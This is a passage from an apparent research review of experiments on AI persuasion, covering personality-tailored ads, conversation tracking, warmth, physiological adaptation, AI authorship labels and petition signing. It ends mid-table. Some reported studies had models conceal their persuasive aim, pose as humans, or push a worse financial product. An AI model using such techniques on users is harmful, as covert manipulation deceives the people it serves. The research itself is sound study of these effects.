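Some of the most optimistic early results came from matching messages to personality. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported four studies with 1,788 people in total. In the first, a GPT-3 model wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements for people with opposite traits, such as "extraverted and enthusiastic" and "reserved and quiet". Participants said which advertisement in each pair was more effective and then completed a personality questionnaire.

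More extraverted people tended to prefer the advertisement written for extraverts. Among 120 people, those who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion had a preference for it that was 0.40 standard deviations stronger, on average. There was a similar pattern for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. All three effects were smaller in a second sample of 471 people (0.29 for extraversion). The preferences largely persisted even when participants knew that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities.

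This method shows that people prefer an advertisement written for their own personality to one written for the opposite personality, but not that either would work better than a good advertisement written for everyone. In the NATO experiment, the same kind of comparison would have made tailoring look very successful, because it would have left out the generic message, which did best.

Another weakness is that the researchers asked participants to judge advertisements but did not measure whether their opinions changed. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) likewise relied on how persuasive people found political advertisements matched to their personalities. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and opinion change as separate outcomes, partly because in earlier experiments an AI's conversational style had changed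 people's trust and empathy without consistently changing what they donated.

Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, found that matching an advertisement to the reader's personality worked for openness but not for neuroticism. They had 400 people rate one-line advertisements for an invented phone, written by GPT-3.5 or by humans and aimed at people high in one of the two traits. People high in openness rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5 after reading GPT-3.5's advertisement for them, compared with 3.69 among other readers. Highly neurotic people rated the advertisement aimed at them slightly lower than other people did, though those differences could be due to chance. The paper dates from December 2025, but the experiment first appeared in 2024 and used a model that was already old.

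The result for openness may also arise because open people are keener on new phones, whatever the advertisement says. The study compared different people reading the same advertisement, and researchers cannot randomly assign personality. A better test would randomly give open people either the matched advertisement or a generic one.

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) avoided several of these problems by including generic messages and measuring actual donations. Participants read six short appeals for cancer charities and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half the appeals and people wrote the other half. Some were generic, while others addressed one of 24 groups defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. For the falsely personalized appeals, the researchers reversed the reader's profile, so a religious,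 conservative older man might see a post written for young, secular, left-leaning women.

In the first experiment, with 658 people, accurate personalization did not increase donations compared with generic appeals, and false personalization reduced them. In the second, with 642 people, accurately personalized appeals received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, generic ones 11.1% and falsely personalized ones 11.0%. The gain from accurate personalization was statistically clear but amounted to only about a quarter of a cent per appeal.

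Caffier and colleagues think personalization worked better in the second experiment because the human writers were addressing people like themselves. In the first, students and researchers wrote for groups they did not necessarily belong to. That may explain a change in the human appeals, but it can't explain any change in GPT-4.5's, because the team reused the AI appeals from the first experiment. The second experiment also found no significant difference between human and AI writers in how much personalization helped, so it doesn't establish that GPT-4.5 benefited from it. Readers rated GPT-4.5's personalized and generic appeals as almost equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7.

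In both experiments, readers found GPT-4.5's appeals less persuasive when they were tailored to the wrong profile than when they were generic. Mismatching had no clear effect on ratings of the human-written appeals. GPT-4.5 may have followed the profiles more closely than the human writers did, which would make a wrong profile more obvious. A campaign with unreliable data could therefore do worse with personalization than without it.

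### Why the results differ

The most precise estimate comes from the *Levers* experiments, in which Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalizing a conversation. In the first, the model's instructions included the user's initial rating and written explanation of their view. In the second, the team fine-tuned models on conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine more details, including age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. In the third, a reward model used all of this information to choose the most persuasive reply.

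Across all three methods, personalization added 0.43 percentage points (pp), with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 pp in any experiment. The average effect of the conversations was 9.4 pp, so personalization made them about 5% more persuasive. Telling the model to argue from information added more than five times as much as personalization did.

This small gain is compatible with most of the other results. Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment leaves room for a gain of up to about 0.9 pp, and Argyle and colleagues could not reliably have detected one of half a point. Salvi and colleagues' estimate looks much larger, but it is also much less certain. A standard way to convert an odds ratio into standard deviations is to multiply its natural logarithm by √3/π:

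ln(1.487) × √3/π ≈ 0.22.

If opinions on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.22 standard deviations is about 5.5 pp, with an interval from −0.4 to 11 pp. This rough conversion probably overstates the effect because the analysis had already adjusted for people's initial opinions. Even so, the interval includes the 0.43 pp from *Levers*. With only about 150 debates per condition, the experiment could not distinguish a small gain from a large one.

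The measured effect of personalization also depends on what the tailored messages are compared with. Experiments that measured political opinions found little or no advantage for tailored messages when GPT-4 also wrote the generic ones and was told to make them as persuasive as possible. Personalization looks more effective when the alternative is a human opponent or a message written for somebody else. Those two comparisons are legitimate, but they don't show how much a campaign would gain by adding personal data to a model that already argues well.

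Differences in the data models receive about users explain less than one might expect. Models received up to nine facts in one experiment and a long questionnaire in another, without a clear benefit. Personality might be more useful than demographics, as Teeny and Matz argue, but the supporting studies here rely mainly on preferences and ratings. A large experiment that compared personality-matched messages with strong generic ones, and measured opinions before and after, would be a fairer test.

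### The reasons people give

A model can use demographic facts to guess what someone thinks, but it doesn't need to guess if the person has explained their view. If the user who opposes lower speed limits is 45 and votes Conservative, a model might tailor its case to local businesses or family life. If she has written that lower limits would lengthen her drive to work, the model can calculate by how much.

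*Levers* measured the value of having such explanations before the conversation began, which may be much smaller than the value of having them at all. All three methods gave the model the user's stated reasons, and the first gave it no demographic facts, but the gains were small. The models used for comparison were also talking with the user, so they could learn the same reasons by asking or as soon as the user raised them.

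The conspiracy experiments provide better evidence that knowing a person's stated reasons for a belief helps a model persuade them. A single message that answered those reasons achieved most of the effect of a full conversation. In the experiments on the Trump and Kirk shootings, a list of facts that was the same for everyone had little effect. Conversations in those experiments did much better, but they were also interactive and meant to persuade, and they contained other kinds of argument, so the person's reasons cannot explain the whole gap.

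*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports a simulation study in which giving a model a user's previous response changed opinions relatively little, while giving it characteristics such as religious belief had a stronger effect. The paper presents the greater influence of a broad profile as a hypothesis for further research. A previous response may contain only a position, without the reasons behind it.

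The evidence that knowing a reader's stated reasons helps a model persuade them is stronger than the evidence for demographic data, but it is indirect. An experiment could compare the two by having the same model write each reader a single message, given either no information about the reader, their demographic profile, or their own explanation of their view. With only one message, a model that wasn't given the explanation could not learn it from the reader's replies, as it could in a conversation.

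## Following the conversation and adjusting tone

A profile gives a model information about the user before it starts to argue. During the conversation, the model can also use everything the user has written so far to shape each reply.

### What tracking could add

Suppose a user who opposes lower speed limits writes, "The buses would all run late." If nobody answers that objection, she has a reason to keep her view. A model that follows the conversation can reply with evidence about bus journey times, whereas the next point in a leaflet would still be about road deaths.

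Tracking the conversation also helps a model stay consistent. Suppose a model arguing for lower speed limits concedes early on that main roads could keep their present limit. If the user later asks, "What about the main road outside my house?", the model should reply that the limit there can stay the same. If it has lost the earlier message, it might defend a lower limit on every road, and the user would have good reason to stop believing it.

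The model can also use her replies to choose its next argument. If she writes, "I don't have children, and I cycle to work," the model can drop its point about school crossings and reply with figures on injuries to cyclists.

A model can infer a suitable tone from the user's messages. If a user writes, "A speeding driver put my brother in hospital," the model can say it is sorry before discussing policy. A user who writes "Get to the point" should receive one short sentence of evidence.

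A model could follow a conversation and adjust its tone well, yet persuade no better than one that presented the same facts in a fixed order. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that a model has these abilities and that they make it more persuasive.

### Conversations against single messages

In two of the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of talking with the model. GPT-4o was 2.94 percentage points (41%) more persuasive in conversation than in its message. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52%).

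The context-tracking explanation predicts these gains, but the conversations also took more time and contained more text and probably more factual claims. Participants also had to type replies, which may have kept them reading and thinking when they would have skimmed a message.

The number of claims probably can't explain the whole gain. At the team's estimate of 0.30 pp per claim, a conversation would need about 10 more claims than the message to gain 2.94 pp, and 12 more to gain 3.60 pp. But in the third experiment, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o made only about 4 claims in an average conversation, and GPT-4.5 made about 10, so some of the gain would be unexplained even if the message made no claims. This calculation is rough, because the first few claims may persuade more than later ones. It also doesn't rule out time, attention or length as causes alongside tracking.

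The experiments in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* came closer to holding the arguments constant, because GPT-4 made much the same main arguments in its six-turn conversations as in its generic messages. The conversations were not clearly more persuasive than the generic messages.

This conflicts less with *Levers* than it seems to. If a conversation had added 41% to 52% to a message effect of about 3 percentage points, the gain would have been 1.2 to 1.6 points, about the smallest effect those experiments could reliably detect. The conversations also lasted a few minutes at most, so the model had less to respond to and less time to present evidence.

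In the conspiracy experiments, a single message that answered the person's own reasons had 79% of the effect of a conversation. The single messages in *Levers* had about 71% of the effect for GPT-4o and 66% for GPT-4.5. Part of a conversation's advantage may come from the model learning the person's reasons, but the studies differed in subject, model and length, so the comparison is only suggestive.

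### Warmth and personal references

Researchers can also vary tone while keeping the arguments the same. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) invented a city considering a flood barrier, so that nobody would have an existing opinion. The 407 UK participants read an assessment in which experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked with an assistant based on GPT-5.4 and answered both questions again.

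The assistant always used the same prewritten arguments that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It was warm with half the participants, praising their questions and using emojis. It was also "contextualized" for half, which meant that it mentioned their job, studies or hobbies and used analogies from them to explain its points. Participants were randomly assigned to combinations of these two styles.

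The plain assistant, which used neither warmth nor personal references, lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding warmth alone reduced this effect by about 7 points, with an interval from roughly 1 to 14, and adding personal references alone reduced it by about the same amount. The assistant with both features lowered confidence almost as much as the plain one, and the 3.6-point difference between them could easily be due to chance.

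Yazan and colleagues suggest that references to a person's background fit a warm tone but seem out of place in a neutral one, and that analogies about someone's hobby dilute an argument about flood risk. Answers with personal references were about 21 words longer, and both warmth and personal references made the text easier to read. When the team adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of these two features were no longer statistically clear, although their interaction was.

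The estimates are also fragile because the sample was large enough to reliably detect only effects somewhat bigger than these, and studies that find effects below that threshold tend to overestimate them. The result is good evidence against a large benefit from either feature on its own, and weaker evidence that either does harm.

The study also measured trust in the assistant and decisions about the budget, and these did not follow the same pattern as confidence in the experts. Neither warmth nor personal references clearly changed people's decisions or how far they trusted the assistant, whether emotionally or as a competent adviser. Between 54% and 60% of the people who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, whichever assistant they had talked to. Every participant talked with an assistant that argued against the experts, so the experiment can't show how many would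 have changed their decision without hearing those arguments.

People who considered the assistant more competent tended to lose more confidence in the experts, while those who felt more emotional trust in it tended to lose less. But they rated their trust after the conversation, so being persuaded may have changed how much they trusted the assistant.

This test used a fixed manner rather than matching tone to the user. The warm assistant praised everyone's questions, including those of people who might have preferred a brisk answer. The software also offered participants a set of questions to ask, which limited how much the assistant could learn from them.

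### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

*Sensed but Not Told*, from November 2026, tested a model that adjusted its tone from one reply to the next. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen. In two of the four, the model received measurements of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during the latest exchange. It was instructed to infer the person's state from these and choose a suitable tone. Participants learned about this only halfway through the session.

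| Outcome | Without signals | With signals | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated persuasiveness before participants knew, out of 7 | 2.33 | 3.75 | 1.42 (0.66 to 2.17) |
| Rated persuasiveness after they knew, out of 7 | | | 0.33 (−0.11 to 0.78) |
| Shift towards the model's position on a 7-point scale, all conversations | | | 0.57 (0.06 to 1.07) |
| Conversations in which opinion moved towards the model | 12 of 46 | 25 of 47 | |

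Ratings of persuasiveness were lower in the second half of the session, but opinions moved about as much as in the first. People may become more critical of a persuader without becoming harder to persuade. However, the disclosure always came at the midpoint, so tiredness or familiarity could also have lowered the ratings.

The effect on opinion is very uncertain. A shift of 0.57 on a scale from 1 to 7 equals 9.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, but the interval runs from 1 to 18 points.

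It is also unclear whether the signals caused the effect. In conversations without them, the researchers removed both the measurements and the instruction to infer the person's state and choose a tone. That instruction might make a model more persuasive even if the measurements were meaningless. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in almost every reply when the model had both the data and the instruction, but in only 15% when it had the instruction alone. So the data affected what the model wrote, but nobody checked whether it inferred emotions correctly. A better control would have been to give the model the same instruction with another person's measurements.

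The adaptive model also used fewer questions. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% for the version without the signals, and its conversations were slightly shorter. Using statements in place of questions may have made it more persuasive. Deep canvassing and motivational interviewing, which both rely on questions, did poorly in other experiments with AI.

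### Does the model form a picture of the listener?

A model could choose the right argument more easily if it could work out what the listener believes and wants. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to understand people's behaviour in terms of their beliefs and desires. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could use this ability to plan what to tell someone.

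In the game MindGames, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows all the effects of each proposal, but the target knows only some. Suppose the persuader wants proposal A and the target starts out preferring C. Revealing two facts, one in favour of A and one against C, will lead the target to prefer A. If the persuader reveals everything, the target will prefer B. Lying is against the rules, so the persuader has to find out what the target knows and values, then reveal only the facts needed to make the target choose A.

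The first target was a program that always chose the proposal that best fitted its assigned preferences. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. In one version of the game, the persuader could see the program's knowledge and preferences, and in the other, the persuader had to ask about them. When this information was visible, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of games and human persuaders won 22%. When they had to ask, o1-preview did no better than chance, while humans won 29%.

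In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with OpenAI's later model o3. They then replaced the program with people, who either played a role with assigned preferences or followed their own preferences.

| Target | Humans, had to ask | o3, had to ask | Humans, could see | o3, could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
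| People with assigned preferences | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own preferences | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

The figures are the share of games in which the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal. Disclosing information at random would win at most about 10% of games against the program. When o3 had to ask about the target's preferences, it almost always failed against the program, but against human targets it did at least as well as human persuaders did. Its leads in the lower two rows of the column for human targets could be due to chance, but its leads when it could see the target's preferences were statistically clear.

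How o3 played helps explain the contrast. Against the program, it asked fewer questions than the humans (4.7 per game versus 6.1) and revealed twice as many facts (5.3 versus 2.5). Against people with assigned preferences, it asked a question in fewer than half its games on average and still won 51% of them. Moore and colleagues calculated that, given the same information, the program would have accepted o3's proposal in only 2% of those games.

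People were easier to persuade than the program for several reasons. They often said what they wanted to know without o3 having to ask. When two proposals seemed equally good, the program kept its first choice, but a person might switch to please the persuader. People with their own preferences could also change how much they cared about something, which the program could not do.

These results are evidence that a model can persuade people without first working out what they believe. They don't prove that o3 couldn't infer people's beliefs. Its failure against the program could reflect poor planning over several steps, or difficulty with a partner that revealed little. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may generate better questions.

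Knowing the listener's preferences may still have helped o3 with people. When people followed their own preferences, o3 won 94% of 18 games in which it could see their survey answers and 43% of 23 games in which it could not. But these samples were small, and the difference was not statistically clear when the team relaxed its rules for excluding games. When people were assigned preferences, the gap was smaller and could be due to chance.

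### Evidence from inside a model

A model's questions are only indirect evidence of what it represents about a listener. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) examined a model's internal activity using linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They trained the probes on invented conversations to recognise whether the listener was being persuaded, the listener's personality and the kind of appeal the persuader was making. They then applied the probes to a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters as it processed existing conversations, including some where one person asked another to donate to charity.

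The probes detected turning points in the conversations. In one, the estimated chance of success fell sharply when the listener refused to donate. In conversations between people, the probes predicted the outcome best around the middle, where most of the persuasion took place. However, one probe wrongly classified a friendly goodbye as a sign of success, and another wrongly classified a request for clarification as a sign that the listener was less agreeable.

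The model's internal activity therefore contains information about the listener, at least in a rough form. But the model was only reading conversations, so the study can't show that a model uses this information to choose its words when it is persuading someone. A probe can also rely on surface features such as polite phrases. Jaipersaud and colleagues did not measure any effect on people. Researchers could test whether the information matters by altering the model's internal estimate of the listener as it writes, then checking whether its arguments change and whether people find the new ones more persuasive.

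### When people change their minds

If tracking contributes much, a model should become more persuasive as it learns about the user. This can be checked with data from *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), in which people rated their agreement after every message from GPT-5, not just before and after the conversation. Of the 171 people in the main comparison, some discussed preset statements, such as that social media make people stupid, and others discussed a decision of their own, such as whether to leave a stressful job. GPT-5 was persuasive on both kinds of subject, and in speech as well as text.

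The team sorted 84 participants into two groups by how their ratings changed over time. One group, of 44 people, ended about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position on a scale from 0 to 100. The other ended about 44 points closer. Most of the second group's movement came early, and its members then moved part of the way back.

Opinions moved most when GPT-5 had the least information from the conversation, which is hard to explain if persuasion depends mainly on that information. But the best arguments may come first, and people who have already moved a long way have less room to move further. Later replies might also have prevented a larger drift back by answering objections. The study can't separate these possibilities because it had no version in which GPT-5's replies didn't depend on what people wrote. The two groups may also not be distinct types, since the sorting method can split a continuous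 range of people in two.

Moore and colleagues also had language models play the person being persuaded. Another language model rated how human each performance seemed on a 100-point scale, so the scores are only a rough guide. An ordinary model scored 65, a system that kept an explicit record of the person's beliefs and updated it after each message scored 81, and real participants scored 80. These results suggest that a model can write fluently in a conversation without accurately predicting how a person's beliefs will change during it.

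### An experiment that would isolate tracking

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares giving people claims in response to what they write with giving them the same number of claims in a fixed order. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) compares single messages with live conversations, but does not limit the length or number of messages in the conversations. Yazan and colleagues kept the arguments the same, but varied how the assistant presented them rather than whether it responded to the user.

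Researchers could begin with 15 accurate claims about a policy and have the model present six of them to each person, one per message. In the responsive version, the model would choose each claim to answer what the person had just written. In the fixed version, everyone would get the same six claims in the same order. These should be the six that persuaded best in an earlier test, since a weak set would make responsiveness seem more effective than it is. In both versions, messages would have the same length and delay, and participants would write replies.

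A model that ignored direct questions might annoy people, which would also exaggerate the benefit of tracking the conversation. A third version could therefore acknowledge each message in a sentence before making the next fixed claim. Researchers could compare it with the responsive version to measure how much choosing the right claim matters, and with the fixed version to measure the effect of acknowledgment alone.

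The number of participants needed depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups, each group needs about

16 × (*s* / *d*)²

people, where *s* is the standard deviation of final opinions after adjusting for initial ones. If *s* is 15 points, 400 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 3 pp, about the size of the conversation's advantage in *Levers*. Detecting 1 pp would take 3,600 per group, still far fewer than the *Levers* experiments recruited.

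If a fixed version of the conversation persuaded as well as a responsive one, the advantage of conversation would probably come from the time and attention people give it. A campaign could then get much of the benefit from a prepared script, if people would sit through it.

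## Whether people respond differently because it is an AI

People might respond differently to the same words if they believe a machine wrote them. Researchers can test this by having a language model write every message and varying only what they tell participants about their partner.

### Arguing less with a machine

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a series of such experiments that Tomaino ran with Jung. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were chatting with an AI, and others believed they were chatting with a fellow participant. In both cases a language model wrote the replies and argued against the participant's initial view. People who thought their partner was an AI changed their minds more.

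They also argued back less. Their messages contained less open disagreement, fewer words such as "but" and "however", and fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino thinks this is because people enjoy changing someone's mind but see little chance of changing a machine's. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than people, often because they thought it had no real opinions or had a fixed position. Arguing matters because it makes people think of reasons for their own view, as when someone writes "but evening exercise helps me sleep".

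Three variations support this explanation. Participants argued with the AI more when the researchers told them it was open to persuasion, and its advantage over the supposed human shrank. Giving participants the goal of persuading their partner had the same result. Tomaino reports that the AI lost its advantage when participants read a message they could not answer.

These variations are better evidence than a correlation between arguing and persuasion, but each may have changed other things. An AI that is open to persuasion may also seem less sure of its case. A one-way message may be less persuasive regardless of who sends it, which would leave less room for a gap between the AI and the supposed human. A more direct test would be to ask a random half of participants not to raise objections. If arguing causes the gap, the supposed human should persuade those participants as well as the AI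 does.

Tomaino reports the direction of these results but no sample sizes or effect sizes, so the account is better evidence that people respond differently to an AI than of how large the difference is.

### Conspiracy theories and a supposed human

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was an "expert". Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs, and the label made no significant difference.

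The test was weaker because the researchers never explicitly said that the expert was human. In comments afterwards, 45% of the expert group clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. If the people who wrote enough were typical, about two thirds of the group believed they had a human partner. A true difference of 3 points between an AI and a human would then have appeared as only about 2. The result stayed the same when the researchers excluded people who suspected an AI, although excluding them makes the two groups less comparable.

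Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of more than 500,000 in favour of the label having no effect. A Bayes factor measures how much better one statistical model accounts for the data than another. But the simpler model in this comparison left out the label, the AI's writing style and all their interactions, so the figure overstates the evidence about the label alone.

Participants used words that connect arguments at about the same rate under both labels, so there was no clear sign that they argued less with the AI. That may be why the AI had no advantage.

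In a similar experiment, the AI label made the model less persuasive. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, studied 554 British and American adults who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Claude Sonnet 4 argued with one group as an AI and with another while posing as a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. The researchers added delays and spelling mistakes to make the human identities believable. Belief fell by 7.1 points with the AI label and 12.9 points with the human one, a difference of 5.9 points (interval 2.6 to 9.2).

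The true difference may be smaller, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. They could not exclude the equivalent people from the AI group. About 180 people remained under the human label. If the 87 had responded as the AI group did, the average fall for everyone given the human label would have been

(180 × 12.9 + 87 × 7.1) / 267 ≈ 11.0 points,

which is 4 points more than with the AI label. If the 87 had not changed their beliefs at all, the difference would have been less than 2 points.

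After the conversation, participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human and as a greater threat to their freedom to decide, though being persuaded may have improved their view of their partner. They also reported slightly more counterarguing with the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. This measure included objections they did not write down, whereas Tomaino describes what people wrote.

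Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the earlier one because health matters more to people personally and because people have become warier of AI. They did not test either idea.

### Labels on political arguments

Authorship labels seem to make little difference to how persuasive written political messages are. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. The message was labelled as written by an expert AI model or by a human policy expert, or had no label.

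Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 percentage points. The AI label reduced this effect by 1.04 points compared with the human expert label, but the interval runs from a 2.89-point reduction to a 0.80-point increase. An AI label might therefore reduce the effect by up to 30%, though the best estimate is about 10%. Compared with no label, the AI label made almost no difference. About 90% or more of participants believed the label they saw, so disbelief can't explain the result. Older participants did respond less to the AI label than to the human one.

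The penalty for an AI label can be larger in ratings. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. This may be another case in which ratings are a poor guide to opinion change.

People in live conversations may recognise an AI even without a label. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports an experiment with 1,500 UK adults in which a chatbot shifted opinion by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label and 12.6 points without one. In every group, 98% to 99% of participants knew they had talked with an AI. The experiment is therefore good evidence that such labels don't make a chatbot less persuasive to people who already recognise it as an AI, but it can't show how they would have responded to someone they believed was human.

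In a third group, also seeing the chatbot's instructions, including one to conceal its aim, cut the effect to 6.3 points. But in *Just the Facts*, only declaring the AI's aim made no clear difference.

### Trust, bias and experience

People who know they are talking with an AI still differ in how much they trust it. *Just the Facts* includes an analysis of 2,594 people from three conspiracy experiments. Before the conversation, they had rated their trust in new AI technologies from 1 to 7. Each extra point of trust went with 2.13 points more belief change relative to the control group (interval 1.09 to 3.16):

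predicted difference in effect = 2.13 × difference in trust.

The predicted effect is about 8.5 points larger for someone who answered 6 than for someone who answered 2. The conversations still reduced belief by 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average.

People who trust AI may be more willing to accept evidence from anyone, so trust in AI may not be what made the difference. Researchers could test this by checking whether trust in AI predicts belief change equally well when people think they are talking with a human expert.

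Experiments that change people's view of an AI provide stronger evidence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a model persuaded people less when they saw it as politically biased. The stronger of the study's two treatments also slightly reduced participants' general trust in AI chatbots.

A known financial interest may not have the same effect. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was clearly better. A chatbot promoting the worse fund reduced the share of good choices by almost 30 percentage points. The chatbot was just as influential when participants believed it came from a bank with a disclosed financial interest.

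Experience can change people's responses much more, provided they find out whether the advice was right. In quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI adviser gave consistently right or wrong advice on four questions before participants discussed a final one. When participants saw the correct answer after each question, they followed the adviser 67% of the time if it had been right and 21% if it had been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the reliable adviser had no advantage.

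This learning may have little to do with the adviser being an AI. A good record did not clearly help a conversational adviser more than it helped a one-line hint that only gave an answer. In another experiment, participants followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% versus 65%). But the human advisers were real people who wrote their own arguments, so the AI or human label alone does not explain the gap.

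### How the results fit together

The labelling experiments differed in what people discussed and in whom they compared with the AI.

| Subject | Comparison | Format | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matters of taste | Fellow participant | Conversation | More persuasive |
| Conspiracy theories and other unsupported beliefs | "Expert" | Conversation | No significant difference |
| COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | Conversation | 5.9 points less persuasive |
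| Four US policies | Policy expert | Single message | No significant difference |
| UK policies | No label, but people recognised the AI | Conversation | No meaningful difference |

Arguing back may protect a person's view more on some subjects than on others. No fact can settle whether morning exercise is better, so a person's preference depends largely on the reasons they can think of. In the conspiracy experiments, participants wrote out their reasons before the conversation, whichever label they saw. Arguing further may have added little protection, and each objection gave the model a specific claim to rebut.

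It also matters which human the AI is compared with. People may enjoy trying to change a fellow participant's mind but think an expert is almost as hard to persuade as a machine. Tomaino's explanation would then predict little difference between an AI and an expert. It does not explain why a supposed student or trainee persuaded people better than an AI. Participants may have thought those partners had no stake in the argument.

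The source may also matter less when the evidence is strong. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that logical, factual messages are credible whoever writes them, and that an AI label might do more harm to a personal, human-sounding appeal. Nobody has tested these three explanations together. Researchers could do so by having the same model discuss matters of taste and fact, with strong or weak evidence, while labelled as an AI, a fellow participant or an expert.

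A model can persuade people even when they don't think it is an AI, since it changed beliefs substantially when it was labeled as human. Being seen as an AI can help when people would otherwise argue back, but it can also make a model seem less neutral. People's beliefs about a model's reliability or bias can affect how persuasive it is even when the AI label does not.

It is harder to say whether AI's lead over human persuaders comes partly from people believing they are talking to an AI. In the debates between GPT-4 and humans, participants tended to agree more with opponents they thought were AI. But according to FBK, an Italian research institute, the researchers warned that participants may have guessed their opponent was an AI because they had changed their minds.

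The champion debater study is similarly ambiguous, because the slowed-down AI was less persuasive but also seemed more human. Participants may have argued more with a partner who seemed human, or they may have had more time to object. Repeating the study with randomly assigned "AI" and "human" labels for both kinds of persuader would show how much of the AI's lead depends on what people believe about their partner.

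## Petitions and donations: when the aim is action

A campaign usually wants people to do something, such as vote, sign a petition or give money. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions instead, so the explanations they support may not hold for behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and behaviour after the same conversations.

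### Asking for a real signature

The team ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part more than once. The first, in September 2025, had 8,000 responses, and the second, in March 2026, had 9,950. The team randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions by groups such as the Woodland Trust, which wanted more protection for trees, and Liberty, which opposed facial recognition. About a fifth of participants chatted with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling. The rest talked for about seven minutes with a model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim.

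Afterwards, anyone willing to sign could open the petition, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and submit the form. Only people who completed every step counted as having signed.

| Outcome | Effect, first experiment | Effect, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Directed charity money to the petition's sponsor rather than elsewhere | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
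| Share of own study bonus donated | +4.9 pp | Not measured |

In the second experiment, the conversations led about 20 more people in every hundred to sign but changed opinions little. Support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations, or about 4 points on a 0 to 100 scale if the standard deviation is 25. These points are not comparable with the percentage points for signing, which count people.

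The effect on signing was larger in the second experiment, but the reason is unclear because the team changed the models, the persuasion strategies and two of the petitions. Signing was also easy, since it took about a minute during a survey that people were already being paid to complete, and they could give an email address they rarely check. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to more demanding behaviour, such as getting vaccinated.

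### Where opinion and action came apart

How much a version of the AI changed people's opinions was only weakly related to how many signatures it collected. In the first experiment, which tested 15 versions combining five models with three kinds of instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. If people signed because the conversation had changed their opinion, the versions that changed opinions most should also have collected the most signatures.

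These correlations are too imprecise to rule out a link. Because there were so few versions to compare, the 95% intervals run from roughly −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. Chance variation in each version's results also biases the correlations towards zero.

As in *Levers*, the versions of the AI that left people feeling they had learned more also changed opinions more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. But those versions did not tend to get more people to sign petitions, with correlations of −0.15 and −0.16.

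The randomly assigned instructions showed the same split between support and signing. In the first experiment, telling a model to argue from information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other persuasion prompts. The effects on signing were almost equal, at 12 and 13 percentage points respectively.

In the second experiment, the information strategy was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures.

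| Strategy | What the model was to do | Effect on signing |
|---|---|---|
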